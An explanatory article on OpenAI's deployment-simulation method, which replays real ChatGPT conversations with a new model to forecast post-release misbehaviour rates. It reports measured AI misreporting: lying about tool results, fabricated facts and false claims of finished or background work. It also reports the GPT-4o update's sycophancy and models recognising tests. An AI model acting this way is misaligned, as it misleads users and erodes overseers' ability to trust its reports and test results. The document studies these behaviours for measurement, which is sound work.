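# Using real user conversations to predict how a language model will misbehave after release

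## Why tests before release can miss how a model behaves in use

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Before a company releases a new model, it runs tests, partly to find out whether the model will misbehave, for example by giving dangerous advice or lying about its own work. In one fairly new kind of test, the developer takes real conversations that people had with the previous model, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts the bad replies. The developer uses this count to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, and can later check the forecast against the replies users got.

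OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this method deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), using conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They work at OpenAI, so most of the evidence on the method comes from one developer examining its own models.

A model can score better than its predecessor on the usual tests and still misbehave more often once people start using it. The work starts from this weakness in the tests.

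### Turns, graders and rates

In a conversation with a chatbot, the user and the model alternate writing messages. Each message is a turn, and the model's messages are the assistant turns. A released model's production traffic is all the conversations that real users have with it.

Many recent models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Some misbehaviour shows up only in that reasoning, and the reply alone might look fine. For instance, Williams and colleagues count a reply as a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true although its chain of thought indicates that it isn't.

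Nobody can read a million conversations, so developers hand the reading to a grader: a language model with written instructions to label replies for one particular misbehaviour. The share of replies that show the misbehaviour is its prevalence, usually stated per 100,000 assistant turns. In the production traffic of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, the graders of Williams and colleagues flagged disallowed sexual content in 110.2 replies per 100,000 and unsafe assistance involving self-harm or suicide in 3.7. That comes to about one reply in 900 for sexual content and one in 27,000 for self-harm. (These are a grader's counts, and graders make mistakes.)

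### Looking for the worst, or counting the ordinary

Developers test models for two purposes that are easily confused. One is stress-testing, where the tester puts the model in rare situations to look for the worst it can do. The other is estimating how many of the replies the model will write next month will be bad, and in what way.

Testing whether a determined attacker can make a model misbehave requires a different measurement from estimating how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's flagship model that September, includes a test in which automated attackers try to talk the model into giving harmful assistance. An attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if every attempt fails. That rule is sensible for determined attackers, who need to succeed only once, but the result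 can't be used to estimate how many ordinary conversations will contain harassment or invented facts. That estimate requires a sample of ordinary conversations in the proportions in which they occur.

When OpenAI published tests that covered Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it cautioned that results from deliberately difficult environments do not directly represent misbehaviour in the real world. In a more recent overview, OpenAI treats fixed tests, observation of real use and adversarial searches by AI agents as useful for different questions.

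A model's stress-test score may not match how often it misbehaves in use. Williams and colleagues give three reasons: the tests cover too few situations, their prompts are deliberately hard, and the model may recognise them as tests.

### Too few situations

Developers have to think of a failure before they can write a test for it, so a test suite tends to test only for failures they already had in mind. Users make far more kinds of request than any test suite can cover. A new model may also misbehave in a way its predecessor never did, and its scores on the old suite will stay good because nothing in the suite tests for the new behavior. Adding more prompts in the existing categories doesn't help much, because the missed failures fall outside those categories.

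### Hard prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that recent models handled an older set of requests for forbidden content almost perfectly, so the scores no longer showed small changes from one model to the next. OpenAI replaced it with a harder set of conversations that resemble production data, in several languages and with many turns, and focused on cases its existing models did not yet handle well. Williams and colleagues call this set Challenging Prompts. A grader checks each reply against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that pass.

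Choosing prompts this way is practical because a small test would otherwise be unlikely to find rare failures. At a rate of 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen production prompts would produce 0.04 such failures on average, which in practice means none.

The drawback is that the failure rate no longer measures how often users encounter failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns directly above the scores: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." OpenAI repeated the sentence word for word in the Astra card six months later.

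No single ratio converts failure rates on the Challenging Prompts into failure rates in use. GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the Challenging Prompts on harassment, while Williams and colleagues' graders flagged harassment in 0.063% of its production replies, a rate more than 300 times lower. For sexual content, the production rate was about 60 times lower. For non-violent wrongdoing, which means going along with requests about illegal conduct that involves no direct violence, GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts but still produced 11.4 bad replies per 100,000 in use.

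Scores that are far too high could still rank two models correctly, but they can also rank them wrongly, and the ranking may be what matters for a release decision. In an invented example, 1 in 10,000 conversations has a hard prompt, and each conversation has a single reply. Model A, the current model, fails on 20% of hard prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Model B, its proposed successor, fails on 10% of hard prompts and 0.3% of ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, 10 are hard and 99,990 are ordinary.

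| Invented figures | Failures on 10 hard prompts | Failures on 99,990 ordinary prompts | Total per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | about 100 | about 102 |
| Model B | 1 | about 300 | about 301 |

A developer who looks only at the hard prompts concludes that B halves the failures. Users of B meet almost three times as many. In symbols, if *h* is the share of hard prompts in the traffic, the prevalence is

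*h* × (failure rate on hard prompts) + (1 − *h*) × (failure rate on ordinary prompts),

and when *h* is tiny the ordinary term decides nearly everything. With these failure rates, hard prompts would have to make up about 2% of all conversations, some 200 times their share in the example, before B became the better model overall.

The example proves only that a reversal is possible. If models that improve on hard prompts generally improve on ordinary ones too, the ranking survives, and sometimes it does. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the hate category of Challenging Prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, and hateful replies in production fell as well, from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000. Sexual content went the other way over the same pair of models: failures on Challenging Prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9% while the production rate climbed from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. (Replaying old conversations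 pointed in the wrong direction there too, so a representative sample is no guarantee.)

The way a developer collects hard prompts can also bias the comparison toward the newer model. If the developer chooses prompts that the old model got wrong, the set leaves out prompts that the old model handled well and the new model gets wrong, which are the ones that would show a regression. For example, one test in the Astra card uses attack prompts that other models wrote to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI says it expected lower refusal rates from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for that reason.

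### When the model can tell

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The model may write in its chain of thought that the situation looks like an evaluation, or it may notice the same clues without mentioning them. The clues are often obvious. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, its reasoning relied mostly on features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py", and it correctly labelled nearly every transcript from a conventional test.

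A test becomes less reliable if the model recognises it and acts differently as a result. According to OpenAI, a model that changes its behaviour to fit what it thinks the evaluator wants may lead the developer to overestimate or underestimate its misbehaviour in use. A developer who knows only that the model recognised the test therefore can't assume that it behaved better there than it will in use.

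The problem also gets harder with time. More capable models are better at detecting made-up data and obstacles that look planted to provoke a particular reaction, so a new generation of models may detect that a test is artificial when the previous one did not.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known miss of this kind involved an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The miss had little to do with hard prompts or with models recognising tests. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines roughly as seeking the user's approval at the expense of a better answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according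 to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their replies and adjusting the model towards replies that rate well. For this update it had added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI's early explanation was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main rating that had kept sycophancy in check.

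The update had gone through a fairly full review. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI also ran safety tests, but the ones that could stop a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. In-house experts spent time talking to the model. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of real users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The people who tried the update seemed to like it.

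None of this measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged the trait, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no sycophancy test.

Testing on representative conversations helps little if the developer measures the wrong things. OpenAI's A/B test had real people asking their own questions, which fixed tests lack, but OpenAI was tracking thumbs-up clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that flatters people can do well on all of these.

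Accounts differ on how clear the human warnings were. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports a stronger warning. According to The Decoder's summary, the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but managers went ahead because users in the A/B test came back more often. On either account, OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than some people's unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

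By Sunday 27 April the company could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to soften the behaviour. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then began measuring sycophancy. For GPT-5, released that August, it did so both on a fixed set of messages resembling production traffic and in live conversations. On the fixed set, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast, non-reasoning version. In live traffic, OpenAI found that sycophantic replies became 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying users. The company called the live figures preliminary, and a score and a prevalence are different quantities, so the results are only loosely comparable. Still, the similar drops suggest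 that a fixed test can track real use reasonably well when its messages resemble real traffic and it measures the right behaviour. The live figures came from early A/B tests, so some users had to receive the new model's replies before OpenAI could count the sycophantic ones.

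## How old conversations are replayed with a new model

Unlike an A/B test, deployment simulation doesn't show users the new model's replies. OpenAI piloted it for the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company used it again in April, this time with conversations from GPT-5.4.

### One conversation, five steps

Williams and colleagues divide the procedure into five steps, which an invented conversation can illustrate. In January 2026, a woman planning a family trip to Lisbon asks GPT-5.2 what to see in three days. She then asks which museums suit small children, and then whether the tile museum is open on 1 May. GPT-5.2 looks it up and tells her the museum is closed that day. She asks for a restaurant instead.

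OpenAI begins by drawing user messages at random from recent traffic, each with the same chance. Say the draw falls on the question about 1 May. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to and including that message, with GPT-5.2's first two answers still in it, and deletes GPT-5.2's third answer and everything after it. What remains is the conversation prefix. (A conversation with thirty user messages is thirty times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one. That is right for a rate per reply.)

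The candidate model, here GPT-5.4, then receives the prefix in a setting as close to ChatGPT as OpenAI can make it, and writes the next reply. It might say that it has checked the museum's website and that the doors open at ten, even though it ran no search.

Next, OpenAI runs an automated audit of all the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on its list. The Lisbon reply doesn't add to the list, because OpenAI already tracks invented search results. If the audit finds a new kind worth tracking, OpenAI adds it to the list and writes a grader for it.

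OpenAI then stops changing the graders' instructions and counts the replies they flag. The grader for lying about tools flags the Lisbon reply. Each grader labels only the last reply, so anything GPT-5.2 made up in its first answer would not count against GPT-5.4. If the grader for lying about tools flags 400 of 200,000 replies, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.4 will lie about tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, and the people deciding on the release can take that into account.

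After the release, OpenAI samples users' conversations with GPT-5.4 and runs the same graders on them. The woman's trip doesn't need to come up again, because OpenAI compares rates, not individual replies. If the graders now flag 300 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5. The graders' instructions have to stay the same throughout, because a stricter grader would raise the rate even if the model behaved exactly as forecast. OpenAI also checks whether each rate moved in the forecast direction, and whether users met an important kind of misbehaviour missing from the list.

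### The notation

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X completes prefixes from model Y's traffic. The Lisbon example, in which GPT-5.4 completes a prefix from GPT-5.2's traffic, is part of the GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2 simulation.

For a given kind of misbehaviour, r(X → Y) is its prevalence among the simulated replies, and r(X) is its prevalence in X's real traffic after release. OpenAI uses the simulated rate directly as its forecast:

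r(X) ≈ r(X → Y)

If the grader flags *K* replies out of *N*, Williams and colleagues calculate the simulated rate as (*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1) rather than *K* / *N*. The difference is negligible unless *K* is very small. If the grader flags none of 200,000 replies, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero, so OpenAI can still calculate the factor by which the forecast was wrong.

When GPT-5.4 was run on old GPT-5.2 conversations, the rate of lying about tools, r(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2), was 198.2 per 100,000. The rate in GPT-5.2's own traffic was 65.0, so OpenAI forecast that this behaviour would become about three times as common.

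In X → X, a model that is already in use answers prefixes from its own traffic again. If r(X → X) differs from r(X) by more than chance, the cause is probably some difference between the replay and the real product, since the mix of conversations is the same.

### Why the context stays the same

The production rates of two successive models can differ because the models differ or because people asked them for different things. Bottou, Peters and colleagues illustrate this problem with a medical example in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012). Of two treatments for kidney stones, the less invasive one succeeded in 83% of patients and open surgery in 78%. Yet open surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive treatment had the higher overall rate because doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones,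 who were easier to cure.

In a replay, both models can answer the same messages, so a difference in their misbehavior rates can't be due to one having had easier conversations. The result is a counterfactual estimate of how often GPT-5.4 would have misbehaved if it had written those replies in January.

Williams and colleagues take this view of the problem from Bottou and colleagues, who worked on the system that places advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The designers of such a system want to know how it will perform if they replace one of its models. They can try the replacement on some users, but such an experiment typically took a couple of months and required a finished version of the replacement. Bottou and colleagues proposed asking instead how the system would have performed if the replacement had been running when they collected their data.

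Developers can sometimes test a new system by replaying old data. To compare two programs that recognise images, a developer runs both on the same labelled images and counts the errors. According to Bottou and colleagues, this works only if the developer knows every step between the thing that changes and the thing being measured. They say that replaying old data therefore can't show how many clicks a changed advertising system would get, because clicks depend on people, and we don't know enough about how people decide what to click.

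For clicks they needed another method. Over five weeks and 22 million pages of search results, they randomly varied the minimum score that an advertisement needed to get a prominent position. They then estimated the effect of other settings by giving each recorded page a weight:

weight = probability of that page's score under the new setting / its probability under the setting in use

To check the method, they lowered the minimum by about 18% on a separate slice of traffic, and the measurements closely matched the estimates. Weighting old results works well only where the old and new systems produce overlapping results. It would work poorly for chatbots, because two language models will hardly ever write the same long reply word for word.

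Deployment simulation can rely on replay because it stops after one reply. Generating that reply from the prefix and labeling it requires only the candidate model, its tools and the grader. OpenAI can run all of these, although the tools are difficult to reproduce. To learn whether the user's next message would be angry, OpenAI would have to predict how the user would react to the new reply.

### From what would have happened to what will happen

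Replaying January's conversations with a new model estimates how it would have behaved in January. To forecast its behavior in March, OpenAI has to assume that users will bring similar conversations. News, new features and the time of year all change what people ask, and a more capable model may attract tasks that nobody gave its predecessor. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore treats changes in the mix of conversations as a limit on the method.

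The prefixes would differ somewhat even if the users and their needs stayed the same, because the earlier answers in them come from the old model. In real use, GPT-5.4 would have written the first two answers about Lisbon itself, and the woman might then have asked a different third question. Bottou and colleagues faced a similar problem because the advertisements on one page can affect what a user searches for next. They left such reactions out of the calculation and called this an isolation assumption. They added that it holds only up to a point and needs constant scrutiny.

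OpenAI also assumes that one new reply per conversation is enough. Williams and colleagues say they saw no meaningful gain from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. OpenAI names longer simulations as a possible way to make the method more realistic. Since many prefixes contain several turns, the method covers how a model responds late in a conversation. But it misses gradual changes that the new model itself would cause, for instance by encouraging a user's delusion a little more with every reply.

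OpenAI tests for problems like these separately. In the GPT-5.5 card, it reports long conversations between the model and simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, however, so this is a stress test.

The replay must also work like the product, including its tools and the safeguards that ChatGPT has outside the model. Tool results can change over time, since a web search in March may return different pages from the same search in January. OpenAI left the outside safeguards out of its GPT-5.5 estimates, so its figure of about 0.056% for potential harassment describes the model alone, and it expected the rate in production to be lower. A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), measured both replayed and real conversations with the full set of safeguards.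 Either choice can give a fair test of the forecast, as long as OpenAI makes the same one before and after release.

The graders also have to be accurate, and comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release can't show whether they are. If a grader misses half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate. The graders Williams and colleagues used were powered by GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and OpenAI had already validated them for its system cards. Graders can still make mistakes that are found only by inspecting the results. When GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on the hate category of the Challenging Prompts, OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

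### What the graders count

Eleven of the list's 20 categories cover content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The other nine cover what Williams and colleagues call misalignment, which is mostly deceptive or evasive behaviour. For the misalignment categories, the grader also reads the candidate model's chain of thought.

| Group | Category | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Harassment | Abuse, hostility or threats that fall outside the hate category |
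| | Hate | Demeaning or violent content about protected groups |
| | Sexual content | Sexual material that the policies forbid |
| | Sexual minors | Sexual material involving minors |
| | Violence | Forbidden depictions of graphic violence or injury |
| | Violent wrongdoing | Going along with requests about violent crime or harm |
| | Non-violent wrongdoing | Going along with requests about other illegal conduct |
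| | Extremism | Praise, propaganda, recruitment or help for extremist causes |
| | Self-harm | Unsafe help involving self-harm or suicide |
| | Mental health | Echoing or feeding delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs |
| | Emotional reliance | Encouraging a harmful dependence on the model |
| Misalignment | Lying about tools | Misreporting what a tool returned, or inventing a result |
| | Calculator hacking | Using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched |
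| | Fabricated facts | Stating as true what the chain of thought indicates is not |
| | Conceals uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as settled |
| | Misrepresenting work completion | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question when it hasn't |
| | Claims background work | Telling the user that it is still working when it isn't |
| | Confirmation hacking | Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task |
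| | Claims real-world experiences | Claiming to have done, owned or met something in the physical world |
| | Has evaluation awareness | Writing in the chain of thought that it is in a test |

Evaluation awareness is the only item on the list that isn't misbehavior, since a model does nothing wrong by noticing a test. The list doesn't include ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong date that the model takes to be right.

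Sycophancy, the fault that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update, has no category of its own either. The graders for mental health and emotional reliance might catch some of its worst forms, but OpenAI would have to rely on the audit to notice plain flattery. There is also no category for help with biological weapons, although Sheahan and Carroll include "bio risk" among the 19 categories in their companion study. OpenAI says it could use the method to measure any property of a model in use, so these gaps come from the choice of graders and not from the replay.

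### Whose conversations these are

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four periods:

| Model in use | Dates of the conversations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August to 11 November 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November to 9 December 2025 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026 | about 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 to 26 March 2026 | about 700,000 |

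All four are "Thinking" models, the versions that write a chain of thought. The forecast for GPT-5.4 came from the GPT-5.2 conversations, so the newest prefix was about six weeks older than the first reply OpenAI used to check the forecast.

Before using the conversations, OpenAI automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information, and it published only totals and statistical comparisons. The rate of fabricated facts rose in the GPT-5.5 simulation, and OpenAI suspected that removing personal details was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. It did not explain how. One possibility is that a model's chain of thought mentions that a name is missing, and its response is then written as if the name were known.

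The conversations come only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, this permission is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users. They can switch off the setting, called "Improve the model for everyone", but this affects only new conversations. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless the organisation opts in, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

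Williams and colleagues also left out several kinds of traffic altogether:

- Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, but does not use these chats to improve its models unless the user saves them.
- Conversations by OpenAI's own employees.
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.
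- The API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products.
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. (A separate experiment used employees' Codex sessions.)
- Conversations with attached files, which the replay software could not yet process.

The estimates are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when someone uploads a contract or a medical report and asks what it means, or when a company's customer-service bot runs on an OpenAI model. They don't cover the versions of ChatGPT that answer without a chain of thought, or people who opted out or chose a Temporary Chat, perhaps because the subject was sensitive. Misbehaviour could be more or less common in these conversations, and OpenAI's check after release wouldn't detect the difference because it excludes them too.

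## The GPT-5 series trials: forecasts compared with what happened

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with outcomes for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Each release had forecasts for 20 categories, 60 in total. There was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, and GPT-5, the first of the series, was used only as a source of conversations for its successor to answer.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* points out that the researchers analysed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the real results were already known. Their forecasts for these models can still be wrong, because the replay uses only conversations with the previous model. But people who know the results may keep adjusting their method, even unintentionally, until its forecasts match them.

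For GPT-5.4, the team tried to rule this out by preregistering its forecasts, list of categories, scoring rules and statistical tests with the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans. It also decided in advance to measure the outcome using conversations from 7 to 21 days after the release.

The team registered three hypotheses. The first two were that its forecasts would be more accurate than the previous model's rates and more accurate than estimates based on the Challenging Prompts. The third concerned kinds of misbehaviour missing from the list.

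### The registration and its corrections

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. Williams and colleagues say this was before the release, but Fortune (2026) reported that the model was rolling out on Thursday 5 March, and the system card has the same date. The outcome period began on 12 March, which also suggests a release on the 5th. The forecasts therefore seem to have been registered slightly after the release. This makes little difference to the test, since the traffic used to measure the outcome didn't exist yet.

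After the release, the team made the replay more like the real product and ran it again with the same categories, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests. It registered the new forecasts on 20 April, more than three weeks after the outcome period had ended. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, but outsiders cannot verify this because OpenAI held the data throughout. Even if knowledge of the outcomes did not influence the forecasts, they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4.

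After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the figures it was comparing its forecasts with. One was a programming error in the estimates from the Challenging Prompts, and correcting it improved those estimates. The other was a copying error in the registration, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 322.3, so the error made GPT-5.2's rate look like a much worse forecast than it was.

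Both corrections weakened the case for deployment simulation. The team published the test results for all three stages and used the corrected figures in the rest of its analysis.

### What the forecasts had to beat

The simplest way to forecast a new model's misbehaviour is to assume that the rate will not change. If 16.0 of every 100,000 GPT-5.2 replies included a claim to be working in the background, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is also 16.0. This takes no extra work, because the developer has already measured the old rate.

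The other baseline turns a model's score on the Challenging Prompts into a production rate. For each of nine disallowed-content categories, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

For hate, the three models failed 11.7%, 15.9% and 2.1% of the Challenging Prompts, and their production rates were 11.4, 38.0 and 17.8 per 100,000. The best-fitting line has an α of about 0.16, so halving the failure rate on these prompts lowers the expected production rate by only about 10%. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the prompts, for which the line's estimate was 18.6 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 39.0.

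Three points are very few for fitting a line. For violent wrongdoing, the line slopes the wrong way because the models that failed more of the hard prompts misbehaved less in production. For non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 had a perfect score, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. OpenAI did not design the Challenging Prompts to measure rates, so a method that estimates rates directly should do better.

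### How the scoring works

The simplest score is whether the forecast got the direction of change right. A second score is the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the forecast and the outcome divided by the smaller. For emotional reliance, the forecast was 10.6 and the outcome was 32.1, an error of 3.0×.

For the registered tests, the team used the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is true. Suppose that each reply has the same small probability *p* of being bad. If the grader flags *K* replies out of *N*, the score is

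−[*K* × log *p* + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)]

where log is the natural logarithm. A lower score is better.

Lying about tools makes a good example. The replay forecast was 198.2 per 100,000, the old rate was 65.0 and the outcome was 206.8. The scores for 100,000 replies are:

| Forecast | From the 206.8 bad replies | From the 99,793.2 others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, *p* = 0.001982 | 206.8 × 6.22365 = 1,287.05 | 99,793.2 × 0.00198397 = 197.99 | 1,485.04 |
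| Old rate, *p* = 0.000650 | 206.8 × 7.33854 = 1,517.61 | 99,793.2 × 0.00065021 = 64.89 | 1,582.50 |

The old rate does better on the good replies, because it implies that nearly all replies will be good. But it loses much more on the bad ones, and the replay forecast wins by about 97 points. A forecast of exactly 206.8 would have scored 1,484.85, so the replay forecast was almost perfect here. (Williams and colleagues divide these scores by the number of replies, which turns the 97 points into 0.00097.)

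On average, a forecaster gets the best score by reporting the true rate. However, common misbehaviour affects the score much more than rare misbehaviour. The penalty for forecasting half the true rate is about 39 points if the true rate is 200 per 100,000, but only 0.4 points if it is 2 per 100,000, even though the multiplicative error is 2× in both cases. Williams and colleagues say that they care most about large multiplicative errors, but that this measure is poorly suited to statistical testing. The registered tests therefore measure something slightly different from what the team most wanted to know.

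The score also fails if a forecast is zero, because a single bad reply then makes it infinite. To prevent this, the team applied Jeffreys smoothing, a small correction that keeps rates above zero, to the simulated rates and both baselines. It also smoothed the outcomes when calculating multiplicative errors, but used the raw outcome counts for the registered tests.

### Whether misbehaviour would rise or fall

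To forecast a direction, Williams and colleagues compared two simulated rates, one for the old model and one for the new. For the Challenging Prompts, they checked which of the two models had failed more often. The two methods can be compared on nine disallowed-content categories in three releases:

| Comparisons | Number | Replay right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (retrospective) | 9 | 7 | 4 |
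| GPT-5.2 (retrospective) | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (April forecasts) | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |
| Real rate changed by 1.5× or more | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Real rate changed by less | 14 | 8 | 9 |

In the study's best-known result, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 92% of the 13 large changes, and the Challenging Prompts 54%. An online summary by Williams and colleagues presents these percentages as results of the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 changes belong to GPT-5.4. The other nine come from the retrospective analyses. The replay got the direction right for all four GPT-5.4 changes, and the Challenging Prompts for two.

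Extremism also accounts for much of the gap. None of the models failed any Challenging Prompts on extremism, so that test predicted no change in all three releases. Williams and colleagues counted each of these ties as wrong, which is reasonable because the test gave no warning of the changes that followed, but missing a change is a different error from predicting the wrong direction. Without extremism, the replay was right on 9 of 10 large changes and the Challenging Prompts on 7. Across all 24 remaining comparisons, the replay was right on 17 and the Challenging Prompts on 16.

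The replay also covers categories that have no Challenging Prompts, such as lying about tools. When Williams and colleagues included those categories, the replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

Before a release, developers don't know which rates will change a lot, only which changes the simulation predicts. The simulated rate rose or fell by at least 1.5× in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the real rate moved in the same direction in 10 of those. Both misses were for GPT-5.2. The simulation predicted large falls in violence and violent wrongdoing, but violence stayed almost exactly the same and violent wrongdoing rose.

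### How close the rates came

OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5× across all three releases, with the worst errors roughly ten times as large. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, which was predicted at 1.7 per 100,000 but occurred at 35.2, an error of 21×. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two.

On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.91 over the 60 pairs. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 that there is no such relationship.)

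The published rates show that the replay forecast was closer to the actual rate than the old rate was in eight of the nine disallowed-content categories above for GPT-5.1, three for GPT-5.2 and seven for GPT-5.4. The two retrospective analyses therefore gave opposite results, and averaging them would hide how badly the replay forecast did on GPT-5.2.

There is also an earlier set of estimates for GPT-5.4. In the system card of 5 March, OpenAI published replay estimates for 11 disallowed-content categories, which may not be the same as the forecasts it registered the next day. Like the later GPT-5.5 estimates, these left out ChatGPT's outside safeguards, so OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower. In 10 of the 11 categories, the rate that graders later found was higher. For sexual content, the estimate was 47.1 per 100,000 and the later rate 110.2. (OpenAI had warned that its processing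 and grading could change over time, so part of the difference may come from the measurement.)

OpenAI took these estimates as a further sign that the release was unlikely to increase misbehaviour very significantly. For emotional reliance, the card showed the rate falling from 16.2 to 9.6 per 100,000, but in the later measurements it rose from 12.6 for GPT-5.2 to 32.1 for GPT-5.4.

### The registered tests

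For each category, the team subtracted the baseline's score from the replay's score, then averaged the differences across the nine categories. A negative average means the replay did better. The team used a sign-flip test to check whether chance could explain the result. If the two methods were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Nine differences have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of signs, and the *p*-value is the share of those combinations whose average is at least as low as the observed average.

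Researchers conventionally look for a *p*-value below 0.05. The results at the three stages were as follows, with the average differences in points per 100,000 replies:

| Stage | Baseline | Categories where replay scored better | Average difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | Old rate | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 7 of 9 | −5.8 | 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts | Old rate | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 |
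| | Challenging Prompts | 8 of 9 | −9.2 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | Old rate | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 |
| | Challenging Prompts | 6 of 9 | −6.1 | 0.047 |

The replay never showed a significant advantage over the old rate. Its average was better in April, but that result depended on the copying error. Replacing 74 with 267.7 accounts for the whole change from −7.8 to +3.2.

The evidence is stronger against the Challenging Prompts. In the final comparison, only 24 of the 512 combinations were as favourable to the replay as the real result, which gives the *p*-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues say that this result should not be called confirmatory, because they had already seen the outcomes when they corrected the baseline. The correction weakened their result, so hindsight is unlikely to have produced the advantage. Still, 0.047 is only just below the usual threshold, and the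 March forecasts, the only ones registered around the time of the release, didn't reach it.

The full comparison with the old rate shows how much depends on a few categories. These are the April forecasts and the corrected old rates, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast | Outcome (GPT-5.4) | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
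| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Has evaluation awareness | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | −4.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | −1.9 |
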